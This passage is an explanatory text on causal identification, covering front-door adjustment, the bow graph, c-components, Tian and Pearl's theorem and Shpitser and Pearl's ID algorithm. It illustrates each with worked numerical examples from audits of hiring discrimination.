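| 6 | Σ_m P(m \| a) Σ_a′ P(y \| a′, m) P(a′ \| do(m)) | Rule 2. Without the arrows out of M, the only path between M and Y is M ← A ↔ Y, and A blocks it. |
| 7 | Σ_m P(m \| a) Σ_a′ P(y \| a′, m) P(a′) | Rule 3. Without the arrows into M, the only path between M and A is M → Y ↔ A, and the collider Y blocks it. |

The last line is the front-door formula:

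P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_a′ P(y | a′, m) P(a′).

The symbol a stands for the value we set, while a′ runs over all the values of A in the records. Makhlouf and colleagues print the formula with a in both places and no inner sum, which gives P(a, y), the share of all cases with both A = a and Y = y, rather than the effect of setting A to a.

If the file also contains common causes C, we can apply the formula separately within each value of C and average the results:

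P(y | do(a)) = Σ_c P(c) Σ_m P(m | a, c) Σ_a′ P(y | a′, m, c) P(a′ | c).

Pearl notes that the front-door formula needs a variable M that the treatment affects. Statisticians often warn against adjusting for such variables, but the formula uses M in two stages rather than as an ordinary adjustment variable.

Tian and Pearl prove a single criterion that covers both kinds of adjustment. We first remove from the graph everything that is not an ancestor of Y. P(y | do(a)) is then identifiable if no path of bidirected edges connects A to any of its children, the variables A points to. In the smoking graph, the only child of A is M, which has no bidirected edges, so the criterion holds. If we add an arrow from A to Y, Y becomes a child of A and A ↔ Y connects them, so the criterion fails.

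### A worked example

A chain of nurseries hires childcare workers. Let A be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, M be 1 for an applicant with a childcare certificate, and Y be 1 for an applicant the chain hires. The file covers 500 men and 500 women:

| | Applicants | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a certificate | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Men without | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Women with a certificate | 400 | 320 | 80% |
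| Women without | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The chain hired 180 of the men (36%) and 360 of the women (72%), so the observed gap is −36 percentage points.

For the front-door estimate, we first compute the inner sum, which is the hiring rate if we gave everyone a certificate or took it away from everyone. Half the applicants are men, so the rates are

- with a certificate: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 80% = 70%
- without: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%

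We then weight these rates by how often men and women have certificates. This is 40% of the time for men and 80% for women:

- P(Y = 1 | do(a1)) = 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%
- P(Y = 1 | do(a0)) = 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

The front-door effect of being a man on the chance of a job is −16 points. Being a man lowers the chance of having a certificate by 40 points, a certificate raises the chance of a job by 40 points, and −0.4 × 0.4 = −0.16.

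### Why the method rarely suits discrimination

The other 20 points of the observed gap are the difference between men and women with the same certificate status. The front-door criterion requires that sex affect the decision only through the certificate, so the calculation treats this difference as confounding and excludes it from the effect.

That could be right. Suppose the chain has generous and strict branches, and the file does not record which branch each applicant applied to. Generous branches hire 90% of applicants with a certificate and 50% of those without. Strict branches hire 50% and 10%. Nobody looks at an applicant's sex, but three quarters of the women apply to generous branches and three quarters of the men to strict ones. Men with a certificate then have a hiring rate of 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%, and the other three rates also match the table. The true effect of sex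 here is −16 points.

Now suppose that all the branches are alike and that managers prefer women. They hire 80% of women and 60% of men with a certificate, and 40% of women and 20% of men without one. The file is the same as before, but nothing is confounded, so the effect is the whole observed gap of −36 points. An auditor who used the front-door formula here would report less than half of the effect and would leave out the unequal treatment of equally qualified people, which is what most people mean by discrimination.

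Wu and Robeva prove that the front-door formula can fail whenever some directed path from A to Y bypasses M. Their proof uses a case in which M is unrelated to both A and Y, where the formula can miss the whole effect. For example, if the certificate is irrelevant and the chain hires 40% of women and 20% of men purely because of their sex, then with equal numbers of men and women the formula gives 30% for both, which implies no effect. The criterion's other two conditions are less strict. Wu and Robeva, as well as Freni and colleagues, give graphs in which the formula is correct although the criterion fails.

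Shah, Shanmugam and Kocaoglu (2023), in *Front-door Adjustment Beyond Markov Equivalence with Limited Graph Knowledge*, tried a related method on a German credit file with 1,000 applicants. The protected attribute was age, split at 25, and the outcome was good or bad credit risk. Their method does not need the whole graph, but it does need a complete list of the variables that age influences directly. The outcome cannot be on the list, so the method assumes that age has no direct effect on credit risk. It gives two formulas for the effect of age, which should agree. When the list consisted of dependants, savings and job, the estimates were 1.25 and 1.05 percentage points. Without job, they were 0.84 and −0.46. Shah and colleagues infer that the shorter list is wrong and that age probably does influence a person's job directly. This is reasonable, but agreement between the formulas is not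 evidence against direct discrimination, because it follows from independences that the method tests in the data, and these can hold whether or not age also affects the outcome directly.

Front-door adjustment is rare outside audits too. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) describes it as virtually absent from the social sciences. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), Imbens writes that he knows of no application in economics that explicitly uses it, and he reviews the objections to the smoking example. The statistician David Freedman thought that the gene might also affect tar deposits, that smoking might cause cancer other than through tar, and that nobody could measure tar accurately in living people. Imbens adds that a person's work environment might affect both tar and cancer. Pearl did not defend the example against Freedman and said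 he would defer to cancer specialists. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) also describes applications as few, but cites recent ones in epidemiology. One estimates how much an ambulance equipped to treat strokes improves patients' recovery, with the time until they receive a clot-dissolving drug as the mediator. Most of the benefit plausibly comes from faster treatment, but it is much less plausible that an employer who discriminates does so only through a certificate.

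### What the formula measures when the attribute acts directly

The figure of −16 points is still meaningful if managers do prefer women. Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues (2017) show in *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects* that the front-door formula then captures the part of the effect that goes through M. In the nursery example, suppose men obtained certificates as often as women do, while managers went on treating men and women as they do now. The men's hiring rate would rise from 36% to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. The women's rate would stay at 72%, so the overall rate would rise from 54% to 62%, which is what the front-door formula gave for P(Y = 1 | do(a0)). This overall rate is correct in both the story of the two kinds of branches and the story of the biased managers, but it equals the hiring rate if all applicants were women only in the story of the branches.

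The auditor can therefore drop the assumption that sex has no direct effect on the decision, but learns only about the effect that passes through the certificate. The auditor still has to assume that no hidden common cause links sex to the certificate, or the certificate to the decision. Fulcher and colleagues also make an independence assumption about what would happen to the same person under two different interventions, which no experiment could check.

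Wen, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding*, avoid that last assumption by asking about an intervention that somebody could carry out. In one of their examples, on hiring, A is a person's race, M is whether the firm invites the person to an interview, and Y is whether it hires them. Between A and M they place another variable, the race that the application indicates. Some applicants remove signs of their race from their CVs, and studies have found that this gets them more interviews. It is less clear that it gets them more jobs, because they may meet with bias at the interview.

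Wen and colleagues show that the front-door formula gives what the hiring rate would be if every application indicated a white applicant, even if race also affects the final decision directly. For this to hold, the race indicated on each application in the records must match the applicant's actual race. Race must affect the invitation to interview only through what the application indicates, and what it indicates must affect hiring only through the invitation. The auditor also has to record the common causes of race and the invitation, and of the invitation and hiring, so the example compares people with the same qualifications. The estimate will be biased if the records lack a qualification that both the person who sifts applications and the interviewer can see.

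This quantity is useful for an audit because it concerns discrimination at a stage the firm could change by hiding names and other signs of race. But it leaves out whatever happens at the interview, so a firm that invites everyone and then hires only white applicants would show no effect.

### When the assumption is credible

The best reason to leave out the arrow from A to Y is that the decision-makers cannot perceive A. Suppose the nursery managers see only a candidate number and whether the candidate has a certificate, and meet no candidates before deciding. Sex can then influence the decision only through the certificate. If the remaining gap comes from differences between branches, as in the story above, front-door adjustment gives the right answer.

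Deleting names is not enough to achieve this kind of blindness. A manager who reads a full application may guess an applicant's sex from a school, a hobby or a career break. Even a manager who never considers an applicant's sex may mark people down for career breaks. If the file omits these details, or the auditor leaves them out of M, they form a path from sex to the decision that bypasses M.

The opposite case is a decision that depends only on recorded inputs, such as a score that a computer calculates from a fixed list. If M contains all the inputs, men and women with the same inputs have the same chance of success. The inner sum in the front-door formula is then P(y | m), and the formula reduces to P(y | a), the rate the auditor already observed. Front-door adjustment can change the answer only if the deciders cannot perceive A but do respond to something else, such as the branch, that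 is missing from the file and is associated with A without being an effect of it.

The branch must also be unrelated to the certificate among applicants of the same sex. If the generous branches are in towns with a training college, more of their applicants will have certificates, and the formula fails even though the managers are blind. In a comment on Pearl's 1995 paper, the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth wrote that situations where one could confidently rule out such a link "seem likely to be exceptional". *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) addresses the case where a hidden common cause affects the mediator.

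With only A, M and Y on file, the auditor cannot test the front-door assumptions, because the front-door graph is compatible with every possible set of records. Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, show that a fourth variable, which they call an anchor, can help. The anchor must not be an effect of A, but it must be associated with A, and also with Y among cases with the same A and M.

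In the nursery example, the anchor might be the website where an applicant saw the advertisement. Suppose half the applicants come from a site where 40% are men and half from a site where 60% are. Within each site, the auditor adjusts for sex to compute what the hiring rate would be if everyone had a certificate. If the managers are blind to sex and the site has no other connection with the decision, both rates are 70%. If the managers prefer women, the rate is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 80% = 72% for the site with fewer men and 68% for the other. Bhattacharya and Nabi prove that equal rates support the front-door assumptions, provided that no influences cancel exactly. Unequal rates are harder to interpret, since managers might also favour applicants from one site because of the site itself. The test also needs a lot of data. With the example's 1,000 applicants, the 4-point difference would have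 a standard error of about 4 points.

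## How a hidden common cause makes an effect unrecoverable

An auditor who suspects direct discrimination cannot rely on front-door adjustment to recover the total effect, because the graph then contains both A → Y and A ↔ Y, as in the story of the two agencies. No method can recover the effect of A on Y from the records and that graph alone.

### The bow graph

Shpitser and Pearl call the graph with only these two edges the bow arc graph, after its shape, and describe it as the simplest graph in which back-door and front-door adjustment both fail. Back-door adjustment fails because the common cause is not recorded, and front-door adjustment fails because there is no mediator. They construct two models with this graph to prove that no other method works either.

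In both models, U is a fair coin and A = U. In the first model, Y is 1 if A and U differ and 0 if they are equal. In the second, Y is always 0. Since A always equals U, both models produce the same records, in which half the applicants are men and the firm rejects everyone. Suppose we now set A to 1 for everyone. In the first model, A no longer follows U, so they differ for half the applicants, and the firm hires those applicants. In the second, the firm still rejects everyone. P(Y = 1 | do(a1)) is therefore 50% in the first model and 0% in the second.

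These records violate positivity, because nobody was hired. Shpitser and Pearl fix this by having each firm accept each application outright with probability one half and apply its rule only to the rest. Both sets of records then show a hiring rate of 50% for men and for women, but the rate under do(a1) is 75% in the first model and 50% in the second.

This proves that the hiring rate is not identifiable, but an auditor usually wants the difference between two such rates. Both models have a total effect of zero, because in each one the rate is the same under do(a0) and do(a1). To show that the records do not determine the total effect either, we need models that produce the same records but have different total effects.

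### Three firms with the same records

Suppose a firm's file covers 800 applicants. It hired 160 of the 400 men (40%) and 240 of the 400 women (60%). Some of the vacancies were urgent and the rest were not, but the file omits this. Here are three firms that could have produced these figures:

| | Men, urgent | Men, other | Women, urgent | Women, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
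| Firm 2 | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Firm 3 | 85% | 25% | 75% | 15% |

At firm 1, urgency makes no difference, so nothing confounds sex and the decision. At firms 2 and 3, half the applicants apply for urgent vacancies, and three quarters of those applicants are women. Three quarters of the applicants for the other vacancies are men. A quarter of the men and three quarters of the women are therefore up for urgent vacancies, and the overall hiring rates are:

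- Firm 2, men: 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%
- Firm 2, women: 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%
- Firm 3, men: 0.25 × 85% + 0.75 × 25% = 40%
- Firm 3, women: 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 15% = 60%

If we made all the applicants men, half of them would still be applying for urgent vacancies, and the same is true if we made them all women. So we average the two rates for each sex with equal weights:

| | P(Y = 1 \| do(a1)) | P(Y = 1 \| do(a0)) | Total effect of being a man |
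|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 40% | 60% | −20 points |
| Firm 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Firm 3 | 55% | 45% | +10 points |

Firm 1 favours women, firm 2 ignores sex, and firm 3 favours men for both kinds of vacancy. An auditor who treated the 20-point gap as the effect of sex would accuse firm 3 of discriminating against men, when it discriminates against women.

More data cannot distinguish the three firms, because all three are equally likely to produce any given set of records of sex and decision. Many other firms also fit the records, so the records only narrow the effect to a range, here from −60 to +40 points.

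Men and women apply for both kinds of vacancy, so no combination is missing, unlike in the story of the two agencies. If the file included urgency, the auditor could adjust for it and get the right answer for all three firms.

### What does not help, and what might

Asking a narrower question, such as what the hiring rate would be if all applicants were women, does not help the auditor. Chen and Darwiche (2025), in *On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability*, prove that, given only a graph and the distribution of the records, the probability of an outcome under an intervention is identifiable either for every value of the intervention and outcome or for none. They also show that knowing which values the variables can take does not help. In the example, the auditor could know that urgency has two values and still be unable to tell the firms apart.

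Recording more variables does not help either, unless they let the auditor delete the bidirected edge. Suppose the file also contains age, education and forty other characteristics, but some hidden factor may still influence both sex and the decision. All the extra variables may be irrelevant under this graph, and then the three firms remain possible. The auditor also cannot avoid the problem by studying a consequence of the decision, such as being on the payroll a year later. Shpitser and Pearl prove that if the effect on Y is not identifiable, neither is the effect on a new variable that depends only on Y.

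One test for direct discrimination compares men and women who have the same values of certain recorded variables, and attributes any remaining gap to the arrow A → Y. The variables must be chosen so that A and Y would be independent if we deleted that arrow. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that hidden common causes can make such a choice impossible. In the bow graph, A ↔ Y remains after we delete the arrow, and no recorded variable blocks it. Firm 2 would fail the test even though it never considers an applicant's sex.

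Knowledge that a graph cannot express is sometimes enough to recover an effect. Chen and Darwiche give the example of a company where an employee's degree, which is not on file, influences both job level and salary, so the effect of job level on salary is not identifiable. But suppose the auditor learns that the company sets job level by age alone for employees with more than ten years' experience. Among these employees, the degree no longer influences job level, so the auditor can recover the effect from their salaries at each level. The result also holds for the whole company, because in this example experience can influence salary only through job level. The auditor would need good evidence for such a rule, since they could not tell from the salary records whether the company had followed it.

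### An effect that survives two hidden common causes

Hidden common causes do not always make an effect unrecoverable. Tian and Pearl work through a graph with four variables and two bidirected edges, which we can turn into a hiring example. Let A be sex, M₁ whether the applicant has a certificate, M₂ whether the applicant passed a written test, and Y the decision. The arrows are:

- A → M₁ and A → Y
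- M₁ → M₂ and M₁ → Y
- M₂ → Y

The examiners do not know who wrote which paper, and we assume that sex affects the result only through the certificate. Applicants took the test at one of two centres, U₁, but the file does not record which. One centre marks more leniently and, because of its location, receives more men. This gives the edge A ↔ M₂. Motivation, U₂, is not on file either. Motivated applicants more often have a certificate and do better at interview, which gives the edge M₁ ↔ Y. We assume that motivation is unrelated to sex.

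Back-door adjustment fails here. Only M₂ can block the path A ↔ M₂ → Y, but M₂ lies on a causal path from sex to the decision, so adjusting for it would remove part of the effect. Front-door adjustment fails because sex may influence the decision directly. To find another way, we write out the distribution of the records as a sum over both hidden variables. No term contains both U₁ and U₂, and the two are independent, so the sum splits into a product:

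P(a, m₁, m₂, y) = Q₁ × Q₂, where

Q₁ = Σ P(u₁) P(a | u₁) P(m₂ | m₁, u₁), summed over u₁

Q₂ = Σ P(u₂) P(m₁ | a, u₂) P(y | a, m₁, m₂, u₂), summed over u₂.

Q₁ contains the terms for A and M₂, and Q₂ contains the terms for M₁ and Y. Tian and Pearl call the groups {A, M₂} and {M₁, Y} *c-components*, short for confounded components. Two variables are in the same c-component if a path of only bidirected edges connects them. A variable with no bidirected edges is a c-component by itself. Q₁ and Q₂ are the *c-factors* of the two groups.

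The definitions of Q₁ and Q₂ involve hidden variables, but we can compute both from the records. If we sum the product over y, the last term of Q₂ disappears:

P(a, m₁, m₂) = Q₁ × Σ P(u₂) P(m₁ | a, u₂).

The remaining sum is P(m₁ | a), because motivation is unrelated to sex. Dividing by it gives Q₁, and dividing the full distribution by Q₁ gives Q₂:

Q₁ = P(a) P(m₂ | a, m₁)

Q₂ = P(m₁ | a) P(y | a, m₁, m₂).

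Now we intervene on sex. As in the truncated factorisation, this deletes the term for A, which is P(a | u₁) in Q₁. We cannot delete it directly, because we do not know its value. However, a appears nowhere else in Q₁, and P(a | u₁) adds up to 1 over the two values of a. Summing Q₁ over a therefore has the same result as deleting the term:

P(m₁, m₂, y | do(a)) = P(m₁ | a) P(y | a, m₁, m₂) Σ_a′ P(a′) P(m₂ | a′, m₁).

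Everything on the right is computable from the records. Summing over m₁ and m₂ gives P(y | do(a)).

### The calculation with numbers

Suppose the file covers 500 men and 500 women:

| | Applicants | Passed the test | Hired, of those who passed | Hired, of those who failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a certificate | 200 | 70% | 80% | 30% |
| Men without | 300 | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| Women with a certificate | 300 | 50% | 70% | 20% |
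| Women without | 200 | 30% | 60% | 10% |

The firm hired 265 of the men (53%) and 185 of the women (37%), so the observed gap is 16 points.

We first remove the influence of the test centre by averaging the men's and women's pass rates. Half the applicants are men, so the averages are 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60% with a certificate and 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40% without. These are the rates we would expect if applicants' sex were unrelated to where they took the test.

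If all applicants were men, 40% would have a certificate. The firm would hire 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% of these, and 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40% of the others. If all were women, 60% would have a certificate, and the corresponding hiring rates would be 50% and 30%. So

- P(Y = 1 | do(a1)) = 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%
- P(Y = 1 | do(a0)) = 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%

Being a man raises the chance of getting a job by 6 percentage points, and the other 10 points of the gap come from the test centres.

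The formula does not correct for motivation and does not need to. Men with a certificate are more motivated than men without one, but this would be equally true if all the applicants were men, so the recorded hiring rates already reflect the right mix of motivated and unmotivated people. Motivation would matter if the auditor wanted to know how much a certificate improves an applicant's chances. That effect is not identifiable from the same file, because M₁ → Y and M₁ ↔ Y form a bow.

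In *Average Causal Effect Estimation in DAGs with Hidden Variables*, Guo and Nabi (2024) rewrite Tian and Pearl's formula to separate the people the intervention changes from those it leaves as they are. Under do(a1), the men remain men, and their hiring rate is the recorded 53%. For the women, we combine their own pass rates with the men's certificate rates and hiring rates, which gives 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 35% = 43%. The average of 53% and 43% is 48%, as before. The auditor also learns that the firm, which hired 37% of the women in the file, would have hired 43% of them had they been men.

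### Tian and Pearl's theorem

The same steps work in many other graphs. The distribution of the records is always the product of the c-factors, and we can compute every c-factor. To do so, we list the variables so that causes come before effects, take the probability of each variable given all the earlier ones, and multiply these probabilities for the variables in the c-component. In a Markovian model, every variable forms its own c-component, so the distribution is the familiar product of each variable's probability given its parents.

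A c-factor is also an interventional distribution, the one its variables would have if we set all the other variables to fixed values. Q₂, for example, is the joint distribution that certificates and decisions would have if we fixed everyone's sex and test result. Some interventional distributions are therefore identifiable in any graph with more than one c-component, however many hidden common causes it has.

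An intervention on A deletes one term from the c-factor that contains A, which we can call Q_A. Summing Q_A over a does the same job, provided that no other term in Q_A depends on a. The terms that depend on a are those of A's children. So the method works if no child of A is in the same c-component as A. Tian and Pearl prove that this condition is also necessary:

The effect of a single variable A on all the other variables together is identifiable if and only if no path of bidirected edges connects A to any of its children.

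If the condition holds, the distribution of the other variables under do(a) is

(P(v) / Q_A) × Σ_a′ Q_A.

Tian and Pearl prove that the condition is necessary. For any graph that violates it, they construct two models that give the same distribution of recorded data but different results for the intervention.

The front-door graph meets the condition. Its c-components are {A, Y} and {M}, with c-factors Q_A = P(a) P(y | a, m) and P(m | a) respectively. Substituting these into the theorem's formula and summing over m gives the front-door formula without the seven lines of do-calculus.

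In the bow graph, A and its child Y are in the same c-component, and Q_A is P(a, y). Summing it over a gives P(y), which is 50% in the file of 800 applicants. This is correct for firm 2 under both interventions, because its decisions do not depend on sex, but wrong for the other two firms, where the term for Y also contains a.

The condition concerns paths of bidirected edges, so two hidden causes can violate it together even if neither would alone. In the example with the written test, suppose that applicants who are good with words do better both in the test and at interview. This adds the edge M₂ ↔ Y. Hidden causes now link sex to the test result and the test result to the decision. None of them influences both sex and the decision, but A ↔ M₂ ↔ Y is a path of bidirected edges from A to its child Y, so the theorem's condition fails.

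The effect of sex on the decision alone also cannot be identified, because the graph now contains a hedge, a structure that rules out identification. If we ignore the test result, the lenient test centre makes men look favoured. Comparing people with the same result also biases the comparison, because it conditions on a collider. A man who passed at the lenient centre may be worse with words than a woman who passed at the strict one, and so do worse at interview.

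Whether the theorem's condition holds also depends on the anonymous marking. If the examiners could tell men's papers from women's, we would have to add the arrow A → M₂, making M₂ a child of A. Because the two already share a hidden cause, the condition would then fail even without the edge M₂ ↔ Y.

*Semiparametric Inference For Causal Effects In Graphical Models With Hidden Variables* (2020) named Tian and Pearl's condition primal fixability, and statisticians have since developed estimators for the effects it covers. If the test results are only pass or fail, simple counts are enough. If the file contains detailed scores, the formula requires the whole distribution of scores for each group, which is hard to estimate. Guo and Nabi replace these distributions with a series of regressions and provide an R package, flexCausal, for the calculations. Some standard bias corrections can produce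 an estimated hiring rate below 0% or above 100%, so they also developed a version that keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%.

### When only one outcome matters

The theorem is about the effect of A on all the other variables together. An auditor who cares only about the effect on the decision Y can use the weaker criterion from the discussion of front-door adjustment, by first removing everything that is not an ancestor of Y and then checking the same condition. The removed variables don't influence the decision, and summing them out leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

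Suppose the file records whether each applicant later rated the firm on a website. An applicant's sex may influence whether they leave a rating. So may the recruitment agency, which the file does not record and which also influences the sex of the applicants. Sex and the rating then form a bow, so the effect of sex on the rating is not identifiable. But if the agency does not influence the hiring decision, the auditor can ignore the ratings and compute the effect of sex on hiring from the other columns.

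Tian and Pearl conclude that the important back-door paths are those between A and its children on the way to Y, rather than those between A and Y, and they see this as a reason to look for new mediators to measure. In medicine, a researcher may be able to find a measurable step through which a drug has its entire effect. In an audit for direct discrimination, where A is sex, the decision is a child of A however many mediators the auditor records. The condition so requires that no hidden factor influences both sex and the decision, and that no chain of hidden factors connects them through other ancestors of the decision.

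A direct link of this kind always makes the effect of sex on the decision unrecoverable, but a chain does not always, because Tian and Pearl's condition for a single outcome is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a firm chooses its recruitment agency (C₂) according to the advertised pay (C₁), and the agency influences the decision only through the sex of the applicants. The type of work, which influences both the pay and the sex of those who apply, is not on file. Neither is the firm's budget, which influences both the pay and how many people the firm hires. The graph is C₁ → C₂ → A → Y, with C₁ ↔ A and C₁ ↔ Y.

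The path A ↔ C₁ ↔ Y connects sex to its child, so the condition fails. Back-door adjustment fails too. If we adjust for nothing, the path A ← C₂ ← C₁ ↔ Y is open, and if we adjust for pay, agency or both, we open the path A ↔ C₁ ↔ Y. The effect is nevertheless identifiable. We first work out what the records would look like if the firm had used one agency for every vacancy, which only requires adjusting for pay. In those imagined records, pay no longer influences the choice of agency. The only path left between sex and the decision, apart from the arrow itself, is the one on which pay is a collider, and we do not condition on pay a second time. We can therefore compare men's and women's hiring rates directly:

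P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(c₁) P(a, y | c₁, c₂) / Σ P(c₁) P(a | c₁, c₂),

where both sums run over c₁. The formula should give the same result whichever agency we choose for c₂, so an auditor with records from two agencies can also use it to check the graph.

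## The ID algorithm: deciding identifiability for any graph

In the example of pay and recruitment agencies, the effect of sex was identifiable although Tian and Pearl's condition failed. Before 2006, an auditor with such a graph had no reliable way to find this out. The do-calculus provided valid steps but no order in which to try them, and failed attempts did not rule out that another would succeed. No one had proved that its three rules were sufficient to derive every identifiable effect. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, compare the problem to polynomial equations. Equations of the fifth degree have solutions, but no general formula in radicals gives them. Similarly, the records might determine an effect that no sequence of the rules can derive.

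Tian and Pearl had also developed Identify, a procedure that works with c-components. But nobody knew whether an effect could still be identifiable when Identify failed (Huang and Valtorta, 2006, *Identifiability in Causal Bayesian Networks*). Two pairs of researchers independently settled the question in 2006. Shpitser and Pearl did so with the ID algorithm, published in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*. The algorithm works for any semi-Markovian graph and any sets of interventions and outcomes. It returns either a formula for the effect or a structure in the graph that proves no formula exists.

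### The seven lines

ID takes four inputs: the outcomes Y, the variables X that we intervene on, a distribution P and a graph G. At first, P is the distribution of the records and G is the whole graph. The algorithm then calls itself with smaller graphs and other distributions. On each call, it runs the first line that applies.

1. If X is empty, sum P over everything except the outcomes and return the result. Without an intervention, this is the distribution we want.
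2. If some variables are not ancestors of Y, delete them from the graph, sum them out of P, drop any interventions on them and start again. These variables cannot influence the outcomes.
3. Remove the arrows into X and look for variables outside X that are no longer ancestors of Y. If there are any, add them to X, with any values we like, and start again. Rule 3 of the do-calculus permits this, because setting these variables makes no difference to the outcomes. It helps because it removes more edges.
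4. Delete X from the graph. If the remaining variables form several c-components S₁, …, Sₖ, write P(y | do(x)) as Σ P(s₁ | do(all others)) × … × P(sₖ | do(all others)), summing over the variables that are in neither X nor Y. Then call ID for each factor. This is the product of c-factors for the model after the intervention.
5. Otherwise the remaining variables form a single c-component, S. If G, with X included, is also a single c-component, stop and report failure, returning G and S.
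6. If no bidirected edge connects S to X, compute the c-factor of S by Tian and Pearl's method and sum it over the members of S that are not outcomes.
7. Otherwise S is part of a larger c-component S′ that includes some of X. Compute the c-factor of S′, holding the intervened variables outside S′ at the values we set. Then start again with this c-factor as P, with S′ as the graph, and with only the interventions inside S′. This is valid because a c-factor is the distribution of its variables when we set all the others.

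Tikka and Karvanen (2017), in *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect*, note that each call to the algorithm carries out exactly one line, so the auditor makes no choices. In a Markovian model, every c-component is a single variable, so line 5 never applies and the algorithm always returns a formula.

### A worked example

This example adapts a five-variable one from Shpitser and Pearl. Each record describes one application. A is the applicant's sex, Y₁ is whether the firm hires the applicant, Y₂ is whether the post is permanent, C₁ is the recruitment agency, and C₂ is the seniority of the post. The auditor asks what share of applications would lead to a permanent job if all applicants were women, which is P(Y₁ = 1, Y₂ = 1 | do(a0)).

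The arrows are C₁ → A → Y₁ and C₂ → Y₂. There are four hidden common causes:

- C₁ ↔ Y₁: urgency affects which agency the firm uses and how readily it hires.
- C₁ ↔ C₂: the department's budget affects the choice of agency and the seniority of the post.
- A ↔ C₂: working hours affect who applies and how senior the post is.
- C₂ ↔ Y₂: the type of project affects whether the post is senior and whether it is permanent.

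The missing edges are strong assumptions. For instance, they imply that seniority has no influence on the hiring decision, which would be true at few real firms.

Tian and Pearl's condition fails here, because A ↔ C₂ ↔ C₁ ↔ Y₁ connects sex to its child. ID nevertheless finds a formula:

- All the variables are ancestors of an outcome, so lines 1 and 2 do not apply. The agency influences the outcomes only through sex, so line 3 adds it to the intervention. We now need P(y₁, y₂ | do(a, c₁)).
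- Without A and C₁, the remaining c-components are {Y₁} and {C₂, Y₂}. Line 4 therefore gives Σ P(y₁ | do(a, c₁, c₂, y₂)) P(c₂, y₂ | do(a, c₁, y₁)), summed over c₂.
- For P(c₂, y₂ | do(a, c₁, y₁)), none of the intervened variables is an ancestor of C₂ or Y₂. Line 2 removes them, and line 1 returns P(c₂, y₂).
- For P(y₁ | do(a, c₁, c₂, y₂)), line 2 reduces the graph to C₁, A and Y₁, whose c-components are {A} and {C₁, Y₁}. Line 7 computes the c-factor P(c₁) P(y₁ | a, c₁) and reduces the graph to C₁ and Y₁. No arrow joins these two, so line 2 sums out C₁ and line 1 returns Σ P(c₁) P(y₁ | a, c₁).

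Summing P(c₂, y₂) over c₂ leaves P(y₂), so the final formula is

P(y₁, y₂ | do(a)) = P(y₂) Σ P(c₁) P(y₁ | a, c₁), summed over c₁.

Suppose 40% of applications are for permanent posts, and 60% of applications come through a large agency and the rest through a small one. The firm hires 30% of the women from the large agency and 20% of the women from the small one. If all applicants were women, the firm would hire 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% = 26% of them, and 0.4 × 26% = 10.4% of applications would lead to a permanent job. The share of women in the file who got a permanent job may be quite different, because working hours link applicants' sex to seniority, which affects whether the post is permanent.

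### The same graph with one more arrow

Now suppose the agency also advises the firm on how senior to make the post, which adds the arrow C₁ → C₂. Line 3 no longer applies, because the agency now influences whether the post is permanent. Without A, the other four variables form a single c-component, Y₁ ↔ C₁ ↔ C₂ ↔ Y₂. The full graph is also a single c-component, because A ↔ C₂ connects A to the rest. The algorithm therefore fails at line 5.

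Two imaginary firms show that no formula could have worked. Let the hidden common causes be fair coins that show 0 or 1: U₁ for urgency, U₂ for the budget, U₃ for the project and U₄ for working hours. The symbol ⊕ means that the result is 1 if an odd number of the terms are 1, and 0 otherwise. At both firms, A = U₄ and C₁ = U₁ ⊕ U₂. The other equations are:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C₂ | C₁ ⊕ U₂ ⊕ U₃ ⊕ U₄ | C₁ ⊕ U₂ ⊕ U₃ |
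| Y₁ | A ⊕ U₁ | U₁ |
| Y₂ | C₂ ⊕ U₃ | C₂ ⊕ U₃ |

A coin that enters a sum twice cancels out. Y₁ and Y₂ therefore both equal U₁ ⊕ U₄ at firm 1, and both equal U₁ at firm 2. So each firm hires exactly the applicants who apply for permanent posts, who are half of the total. Sex, agency and seniority look like independent coin tosses in both files, and the files have the same distribution.

If all applicants were women, A would always be 0. At firm 1, Y₁ would be U₁, but Y₂ would still be U₁ ⊕ U₄, because working hours would still affect seniority. Y₁ and Y₂ would agree only half the time, and 25% of applications would lead to a permanent job. At firm 2, the figure would stay at 50%. These files violate positivity, since nobody gets a temporary job. We can fix this by having both firms make the opposite choice about permanence in one case in ten. The files still match, and the answers are 25%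 for firm 1 and 45% for firm 2.

The auditor can still compute the two rates separately. Adjusting for the agency gives the hiring rate under do(a), and because sex does not influence whether a post is permanent, the rate of permanent posts under do(a) is the same as the observed rate. But the records do not determine how often being hired and the post being permanent would occur together under do(a).

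### C-forests and hedges

Whenever ID fails, the graph contains a hedge. Roughly, a hedge is a group of variables tied together by hidden common causes, including one we intervene on. The group contains a smaller group, also tied together, that includes none of the intervened variables. Both groups influence the outcomes through the same final variables. We then cannot use the records to separate the influence of the intervened variable from that of the hidden causes.

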